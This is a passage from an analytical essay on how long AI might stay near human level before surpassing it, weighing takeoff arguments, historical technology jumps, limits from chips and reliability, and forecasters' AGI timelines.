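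Gradualists reply that a method this profitable would already have attracted people to build partial versions. Byrnes concedes that great and sudden breakthroughs in potentially profitable technologies are rare, but answers that some simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, take a long time to find. He also argues that gradualists must name something that would hold the new method back between its first impressive results and superintelligence, and he can't think of anything. This second argument puts too much weight on what one person can foresee, since unexpected engineering problems delay most new technologies.

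Robin Hanson disputes the idea of a simple core. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that capability comes from many small advances by many firms, so no single insight could put one project far ahead. In the 1998 discussion, he argued that better tools had made chip designers more effective for decades without speeding up progress in chips, because the remaining design problems got harder.

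Alexander writes that Hanson's position has lost some relevance. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Yudkowsky thinks events have supported his own view, because a few general methods now perform tasks that once seemed to need a separate system for each skill. But rival companies have used those methods to build models of similar ability, which fits Hanson's expectation that no single project would get far ahead of the others.

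### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examines past jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. The researchers measured each jump by how many years of normal progress it delivered at once. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it gained 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it unmistakable.

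The study found 88 jumps of ten years or more, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | about 2,100 |
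| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | about 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
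| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Large jumps do happen, but 12 in 38 overstates how often, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They treat the figure as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looks at 50 technologies and finds big jumps in 12. Its author guesses that closer investigation would confirm a third of these as large and robust, which would be 4 in 50, and suspects that even this is too high.

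The kinds of trend that jumped give Christiano some support. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that features of products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures had 0.7. People buy a ship to carry cargo at a profit, and size is only one means to that. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air but was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Measures that nobody is trying hard to improve can jump when someone does try. Nuclear weapons are harder for Christiano to explain, because explosive power jumped even though governments cared a great deal about it.

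Transatlantic flight supports the threshold argument. Aeroplanes got a little faster and flew a little further every year, but their speed made no difference to ocean travel until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best liners. AI agents could follow the same pattern. They already finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, but someone still has to check their work. If they became reliable enough to do a whole job unsupervised, the speed of that job could jump even though reliability had improved gradually. Grace notes that people who tracked speed and range separately could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles, and observers of AI can track reliability and speed in the same way.

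Only two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. Chess ratings rose so smoothly that a program just four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 program that drew wide attention to neural networks for recognising images, was a few years ahead of a very short trend.

These results are less reassuring than they seem because a ten-year threshold is too high for a fast-moving field. Training compute grows fourfold a year, so an idea would have to make compute about a million times as effective to put developers ten years ahead. Machines crossed the measured human range on ImageNet in three years, so a jump too small for AI Impacts to count could have taken them from the bottom of that range to the top. The study is evidence against the idea that technologies usually leap ahead by centuries, but it provides much less evidence about leaps of two or three years,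 which could be enough to skip most of the near-human period.

Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden gain in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards than before.

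### What we would see just before a jump

The threshold argument predicts very little warning. Test scores would rise steadily while AI remained a useful tool that needed supervision. Then developers would fix one shortcoming, such as poor long-term memory, and abilities that had seemed unrelated would improve together. An overhang would be easier to spot, because a system would be strong in nearly every part of a job but fail for lack of one part, and a large supply of chips would be ready to run it. On Byrnes's account, the jump would come from a technology other than language models, and the public would see few signs of it. People would take language models for granted while a few researchers published results on toy problems with the new technology.

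Christiano expects much more visible upheaval. Slightly weaker AI would already have made the economy grow faster than ever before. Hanson's view implies that many firms would have systems of similar quality, each a little better than the last.

Progress with language models since 2020 has mostly looked gradual on the available measures. METR's time horizons grew enormously, but through many intermediate models. Anthropic's pace appears to have doubled since October 2025, which is a change in slope rather than a jump. A full year at that pace would put the company about one year ahead of its earlier trend.

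Language models have already produced smaller surprises. Yudkowsky remarked that many abilities seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came out in 2020 and had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The supplement to his book similarly says that language models became far more useful even though their architecture showed only a modest improvement over competing architectures on researchers' graphs.

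The economic part of Christiano's prediction has not yet come true, despite AI's expert-level scores on GDPval. Yudkowsky would expect this, because he thinks regulation and slow adoption keep capable systems from changing much. But AI that still fails at whole jobs would also leave growth almost unchanged, and the evidence on real research work suggests that these failures are at least part of the reason.

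Agents that can do the engineering in a research project but can't answer its main question look a little like a system with one missing part. That part may be research judgement, but Anthropic's comparisons of Claude with its own researchers suggest that this judgement is improving gradually, at least for choices within a project. If so, a sudden jump in capability from adding the missing part is less likely.

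Steady progress is weaker evidence against a jump than it seems, because progress would also be steady up to the threshold if the threshold argument were right. Byrnes's argument is easier to test. He says language models will never be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. If one does, the most important premise of his scenario is false.

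## What could make the period last for decades?

The near-human period could last for decades if progress slowed sharply before machines matched people, or if the remaining distance were much greater than it looks. The crossing time is T = W / v, where W is the remaining distance and v is the yearly progress. Harder research problems and scarce chips reduce v. Skills that machines must learn one trade at a time, and jobs that allow almost no mistakes, increase W.

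Slow adoption doesn't extend the period, which ends when AI can do the work. If AI could do a lawyer's whole job in 2030 and law firms waited until 2050 to use it, the period would have ended for law in 2030. Many arguments for a long period mix slow adoption with slow progress in AI's abilities.

### Research problems that get harder

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Machines might escape one cause of this decline, because they can absorb a growing body of knowledge more easily than people can, but they would still run out of easy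 discoveries.

Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. The industry compensated by adding people and money, increasing research effort by about 7% a year. Harder problems therefore slow progress only when effort stops growing fast enough to offset them. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues prefer, the effort behind AI software triples each year. It can't keep growing that fast for decades, so the further away parity is, the stronger the argument that harder problems will slow progress.

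Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. So one could accept his argument and still expect the near-human period to be short, with slow progress after it.

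His point about computing power matters more for the near-human period. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. Linear gains are enough to cross the human range, as chess programs did, but computing power has to multiply every year to keep performance improving at the same pace.

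Thorstad warns against assuming such growth will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 implied it would become infinite by 2026. He cites projections that it will level off at around 11 billion.

### Chips, power and waiting for results

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's stock of AI chips only roughly tripled in 2025, so OpenAI grew partly by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

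After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That is close to 1% of world output, and four doublings would bring it to about 16% of today's output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy, but it doesn't expect progress to stop around 2029. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models on the computing power they had.

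Physical limits make the growth harder to sustain. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, according to Thorstad, and packing more of them together makes chips harder to power and cool. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on new capacity, and that customers were still asking for more. Better AI can help design chip factories, but people and machines still have to build them.

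Chips that are running models for customers can't be used for research. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. Agents widen the gap because they work with long documents and histories. Chips that could produce 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) a second for short requests could produce only 500 million for very long ones. But a shortage would probably affect access to the best models more than their ability. Epoch AI expects prices to rise and ordinary users to move to smaller models, which improve fast enough to soon match today's best.

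Some experiments take time no matter how many chips are available. If ten training experiments each last a month and each depends on the result of the one before, they take ten months, even if the AI plans each one instantly. Learning long jobs by trial and error is harder still, because an AI that learns to run a shop by running one has to wait a year to see a year's results, unless someone can build a good enough simulation.

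None of this seems to be slowing AI much yet. METR tentatively found that Anthropic faces no major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz points out. Such a short forecast is also weak evidence about the 2030s, when the limits on chips and spending should matter most.

### Skills that nobody has written down

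Peter Denning believes that tacit knowledge will keep machines below human level for ever. David Hugh-Jones's essay *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), published on Wyclif's Dust, argues only that such knowledge will make progress slow. Most training consists of predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Because the text covers so many subjects, a model gets better at many things at once, which gives a misleading impression of how the rest of training will go. A model can read about plumbing and actuarial science in the same format, but practising one is very different from practising the other.

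Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers. This can work even if nobody has written the answer down before, but it requires tasks with right and wrong answers, which are scarce and expensive to make. Hugh-Jones doubts that tacit skills carry over well from one setting to another. A good lawyer would need years to become a good doctor, and even a town planner from Leeds might have much to learn in Bristol. He therefore expects "a slow grind where different domains of expertise are conquered one by one".

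How slow this would be depends on how many occupations developers can take on at once. If there were 800 occupations and developers trained AI for 40 of them each year, they would need 20 years. If each skill made the next easier to learn, so that the number covered each year doubled from the initial 40, they would finish in the fifth year. Machines also have the advantage that once one copy has learned an occupation, all the others can have it.

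The evidence doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. METR's time horizons differ greatly between fields, which suggests that skill in one doesn't fully carry over to another. But they have grown at similar rates, which suggests that some improvements help in all of them. Forecasts about tacit skills have also gone wrong. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne predicted that computerisation would depend on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* observes that generative AI proved this wrong by learning from examples that nobody had turned into rules. Machines can therefore learn skills that people can't put into words, but learning from examples doesn't help when the work leaves no record.

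Hugh-Jones also separates "cognitive AGI", which can reason and learn as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person. If human-level AI means cognitive AGI, the near-human period could end before AI has learned most trades, just as a lawyer can have human-level intelligence without knowing how to fix a boiler.

### Fifteen years from the desert to Phoenix

Self-driving cars are the usual example of machines that came close to human ability and then took a long time to match it. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none got further than eight miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google began its own project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised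 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which didn't happen. Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, began offering the public driverless rides in suburban Phoenix in October 2020.

Self-driving cars were delayed largely because driving requires such high reliability. Americans drive roughly 90 million miles for each death on the road. A car that makes one serious mistake every thousand miles can give impressive demonstrations for weeks and still be far too dangerous to sell. If engineers halve the rate of mistakes every year, they need ten years to get from one in a thousand miles to one in a million, and for most of that time the car still needs a driver.

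Proving that a car is safe enough is also slow. If it causes r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a company's cars must drive n = ln 20 / r miles without a death, where r is the human rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that this comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

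Driverless taxis have since become an ordinary service in several American and Chinese cities. In February 2026 Waymo gave more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and planned to enter more than 20 other cities that year. Its share of the market was still tiny, since Uber handles more than 30 million trips and deliveries a day. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities. The figures are Waymo's own, and its cars drive only in areas it has mapped and can get remote advice from people. If the figures are right, machines have passed the average driver in those areas, and much of the remaining delay is in adoption.

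AI agents face a similar problem with reliability. As a rough estimate from METR's curve, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes, and 99.9% of the time only on tasks of about 20 seconds. To reach 99% on eight-hour tasks, its horizon would have to double nearly seven more times. Horizons doubled nearly eight times in the three years after GPT-4. At that pace, reaching 99% would take about two and a half years, and reaching 99.9% would take about four. METR doesn't have enough tasks to test whether its curve holds at such high success rates, and progress could slow. But the calculation suggests that a demand for reliability would add years to the period, and decades only if progress also slowed.

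Mistakes are easier to catch before they do harm in most office work than in driving. For example, a programmer can test an agent's code before using it. Developers can therefore sell unreliable agents and learn from their failures, while makers of driverless cars could do so only with a person ready to take the wheel.

### The case for twenty years

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gives a median of about 20 years until AI can fully automate remote work, meaning jobs people can do from home, and about a 30% chance that it happens within ten years. Since no benchmark measures this ability, he relies on revenue. He estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for remote work. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that sum in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its average rate.

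Erdil doubts that AI revenue will keep growing at its current pace, because fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He thinks it plausible that the growth rate of AI revenue will fall by about 30% with each doubling. Each doubling would then take 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as long as the one before. If the first took a year, seven doublings would take 26 years instead of seven.

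AI companies' revenue growth hasn't slowed in this way so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. These figures are evidence against an early slowdown, but they overstate the whole industry's growth because the two companies have also been gaining market share.

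Erdil's other argument is that AI loses its advantage in speed and cost as the work gets closer to what human brains do well. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people are hard for machines. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the work of a research agent. Erdil therefore expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. He estimates that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or roughly 10^25 for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10^21.

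By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s, which can together perform roughly 2 × 10^22 operations a second. That is a five-hundredth of what Erdil requires. If the stock tripled every year, it would reach that amount in less than six years, so his twenty-year timeline depends on growth slowing well before then. His test also concerns how many workers AI could replace at once. A single system could match a remote worker, ending the near-human period for that job, long before there were enough chips to replace everybody.

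Erdil's view of AI research does bear on how long the period lasts. He thinks a researcher's job is so messy that it won't be much easier to automate than remote work in general. Automated research would then have little time to speed up everything else. His view fits the case of the agents that did all the engineering for two unpublished papers but made no headway on the papers' questions. Anthropic's doubled pace counts against his view. He calls his own arguments against a rapid software feedback loop "not very strong", and gives about a 10% chance that software progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade without much growth in computing power.

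### Slow to build or slow to use

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. It separates the invention of methods from product development and adoption, which each move at their own pace. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around it, which took about forty years. AI shows some of the same delay. In a large Danish survey of workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, chatbots changed earnings and hours by less than 1%.

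Most of this is about adoption, so it doesn't lengthen the near-human period. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI has to learn many jobs from real use, where mistakes can be harmful. If a system can improve only through use, and people allow only cautious use, slow adoption also slows its progress. A hospital, for instance, can't let a program practise freely on patients. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

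Revenue from adoption also pays for chips. If businesses are slow to find uses for AI, revenue will disappoint investors before spending reaches the trillions that further growth requires, and capability will then improve more slowly. So far, however, useful products have brought in enough revenue to pay for more computing power, even though economic statistics show little change.

### LeCun's wrong route

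Yann LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, however many chips they run on. He points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried about two megabytes a second. That adds up to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much data as a large language model's training text, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text alone can't teach a machine how the world works. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions.

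The comparison shows how much information is missing from text, but not that intelligence requires that information. Children who are blind from birth receive far less data than sighted children and still learn to talk and reason. Developers also no longer train models on text alone.

LeCun also argues that a model that writes one token at a time has some chance of going wrong at each step, so its chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the answer's length. That amounts to a constant error rate. METR's results for models since GPT-4 don't fit a constant rate, but they don't quite refute his argument.

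Even if LeCun is right, the period could be fairly short. In 2024 he said human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to build the alternative at his own company. If language models are a dead end, the period will last for decades only if their replacement takes that long to develop, and the same is true of Byrnes's undiscovered method.

### What recent progress answers

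Machines have repeatedly passed tests designed to be hard for them. On ARC-AGI-2 they overtook the average person within nine months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Hugh-Jones concedes that nobody has found a task that neural networks inherently can't do. These results are good evidence against claims that progress has already stalled or that a fixed ceiling lies just ahead. They don't refute the arguments about tacit knowledge and reliability, because most benchmarks consist of short tasks whose answers a computer can check, and a model that sometimes fails can still score well on them.

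Spending has also kept to its trend. The largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on equipment and buildings in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI had projected in February, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The same trend implies $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom doubled the computing power of the AI chips it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. So money and chips haven't yet run short enough to stop the growth, but each year of growth brings the limit that Epoch AI describes closer.

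The most important objection to the argument about chips is that better software lets developers do more with the same hardware. The table shows how much this could help, assuming that available computing power now grows fourfold a year, that software improves threefold a year, and that parity is four years away at this pace. If spending on chips stops growing, computing power may eventually grow by only about 30% a year, the rate at which chips become more cost-effective.

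| Growth per year | Doublings of effective compute per year | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 4-fold, software 3-fold | 3.6 | 4 years |
| Hardware 1.3-fold, software 3-fold | 2.0 | about 7 years |
| Hardware 1.3-fold, software slows in proportion | 0.7 | about 21 years |
| Hardware 1.3-fold, software stops improving | 0.4 | about 38 years |

A shortage of chips alone would therefore not quite double the wait. For the wait to last decades, software progress would have to slow too. Erdil thinks it would, because researchers need computing power to discover improvements, and many of the important ones work only in very large models. If he is right, the limits on chips and power could hold machines just below human level until the 2040s. Leading developers have added chips every year, so nobody has seen how fast their software would improve with a fixed supply of chips.

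## How long do forecasters expect it to last?

In Davidson's model, about three years pass between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Few other forecasters estimate how long the near-human period will last. Most give a date for one milestone, so readers have to combine a forecast of the period's start with a forecast of its end.

### Why subtracting medians goes wrong

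A forecaster's median date is the one that she thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. It is tempting to subtract the median start date from the median end date. Suppose, though, that she considers three futures equally likely:

| Period starts | Period ends | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2040 | 13 years |
| 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |
| 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |

The median length is two years, and the period doesn't last eight years in any of these futures, even though the median start (2028) and the median end (2036) are eight years apart. The two medians come from different futures. The period that starts in 2028 ends in 2030, and the one that ends in 2036 starts in 2035.

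The gap between the medians can also understate the median length. If the pairs were (2027, 2037), (2030, 2031) and (2035, 2045), the medians would be seven years apart, but the median length would be ten years. This doesn't happen with averages, because the average length always equals the difference between the average start and the average end. In the table, the average start is 2030, the average end is a third of the way through 2035, and the average length is five and a third years. But forecasters seldom give average dates, because even a 1% chance that machines never match people leaves the average without a finite value.

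Subtraction does work if the forecaster is certain of the start date. If she is sure the period began in 2026, its median length is her median end date minus 2026.

### Two milestones on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and can revise their forecasts at any time. Two of its longest-running questions ask when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. Both require a single unified system rather than a collection of specialised programs. One trader in the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against the weaker milestone because of that rule and because the system must also play Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the stronger question on another site, says the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which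 judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio as well as text.

In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI, a gap of four years and two months. By late October, the medians had moved to 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, narrowing the gap to three years and two months. About 1,800 people had forecast the weaker milestone and about 1,900 the stronger one.

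Metaculus also has a rare direct forecast of how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. The October median was 28 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from about eight months to nearly ten years. Superintelligence should come no earlier than general AI, so this interval should be at least as long as the 38 months between the medians for weak and general AI, but it is ten months shorter. An older copy of the forecasts has the same inconsistency, with 42 months to superintelligence and 57 months between the other two medians.

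Part of the explanation may be that the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median difference. Another part may be that only 357 people answered the question about length, and people who expect a fast takeoff may have been more interested in it. The direct answer is better evidence of what those 357 people believe, but it covers some time after parity as well as the near-human period.

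### Every task, or every job

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers include two milestones with a much larger gap between them. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both milestones concern what is feasible, so slow adoption shouldn't affect the answers.

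In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers from six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. A year earlier, the gap had been 104 years, from 2060 to 2164.

This gap isn't a forecast of how long any period will last. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. On a literal reading, then, full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the dates. Researchers may have thought of benchmarks when they read "task" and of nurses and plumbers when they read "occupation". In the comments on *The case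 for AGI by 2030*, one commenter suspects that the respondents didn't think very carefully about automating all jobs.

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question, asking some people for the year by which a milestone had a given probability and others for its probability by a given year. The forecasts also changed over time. In the fourteen months between the surveys, the date by which AI was expected to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. These results suggest that few of the researchers, despite knowing a great deal about AI, had a settled view about when it would match people.

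The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, from April and May, of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It defines AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100, which implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

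The institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The same participant in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* gives little weight to superforecasters' 2022 estimates about AI, because their forecasts of computing power turned out very wrong and their skill was in predicting near-term political events. But a bad record on benchmarks and computing power doesn't show that the panel is wrong about whole occupations, where AI has advanced much less than its benchmark scores suggest.

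### From an automated coder to the best experts

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecasts a series of milestones. It defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is Cotra's parity applied to software engineering alone. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it close to Aguirre's "full" AGI.

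The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median forecasts from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, and his colleague Eli Lifland. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, an AI that matches people at coding, was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert AI, which matches the best people at nearly everything, were roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033, about a year and a half earlier than in January. The gap between the two milestones is therefore about one year for Kokotajlo and three for Lifland. This excludes the time AI spends close to human level at coding before the first milestone.

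Lifland's figures are a real example of the problem with medians. In January his medians for the two milestones were also about three years apart, yet his median for the longer interval from Automated Coder to superintelligence was only two years. These forecasts can be consistent, because a future with an early start and a very long interval delays the median end date much more than it lengthens the median interval.

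Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree mainly about how fast AI will gain research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Lifland, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, calls this rate "by far the most important parameter" for what happens after the Automated Coder. In the group's model, getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes one year with Kokotajlo's median settings. Changing only this rate to Lifland's lower value makes it 1.75 years. There is little evidence to settle the disagreement, because developers have only begun to measure how well AI picks research directions.

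The date of the Automated Coder depends on guesses that are even harder to check. Kokotajlo thought it would need to complete, at an 80% success rate, tasks that take a person a year. Lifland's figure was 125 years, since a large software project takes the work of many people. METR's tests can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises another input to the group's model, the one that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. Changing this input alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

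Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reduced their dependence on time horizons in August. Their preferred method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the time until an Automated Coder is

t = d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the uplift now, U is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's medians are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. That gives log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months and end in mid-2028. If uplift were really 1.04, which he regards as roughly a lower bound, the wait would be about 44 months. If it were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, and doubled every three and a half months, the wait would be just over nine.

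The group's three methods, based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, took the unusual step of limiting the length directly. The group's model omits the automation of chip design and production, which could prevent a very long passage from Automated Coder to top-expert AI, so he gave each simulated future a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. At most half of his simulated passages can therefore last more than five years, and at most a quarter more than ten. He also set a minimum of six months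 in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for research steps that the model omits and AI can't speed up. These limits are guesses, so his forecast depends directly on his own judgement.

All the group's forecasts since August assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down, the milestones will come later.

### How the dates moved

Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his and Kokotajlo's past forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo's 2018 forecasts implied a median of about 2070. By late 2022 his median was 2027, and it stayed there for more than two years. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Both medians then moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, and the Metaculus median for general AI did much the same.

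| Time of forecast | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Metaculus, general AI | Kokotajlo, top-expert AI | Lifland, top-expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | April to May 2027 | – | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| October and November 2025 | – | June 2033 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | – | – | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | – | – | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
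| June and July 2026 | June to August 2028 | October 2032 | – | – |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | – | – |

During 2025, AI progressed more slowly than *AI 2027* had depicted, and the AI Futures Project became less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. According to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), its rebuilt model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. In early 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, partly because METR's time horizons had grown faster than it expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from a three-year time horizon to a one-year horizon, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

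Newspapers reported the 2025 changes as a retreat from a firm prediction that AGI would come in 2027. Lifland objects that 2027 was the year the group considered most likely, not its median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so comparing the group's old most likely year with its new median exaggerates how far the forecast moved.

In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo as saying "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Earlier that autumn, he had given about even odds of superintelligence by 2029, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate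 AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. But he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slowed development.

Mowshowitz also complains that METR's report contained little that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't already said, and that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. If many forecasts changed because of one report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

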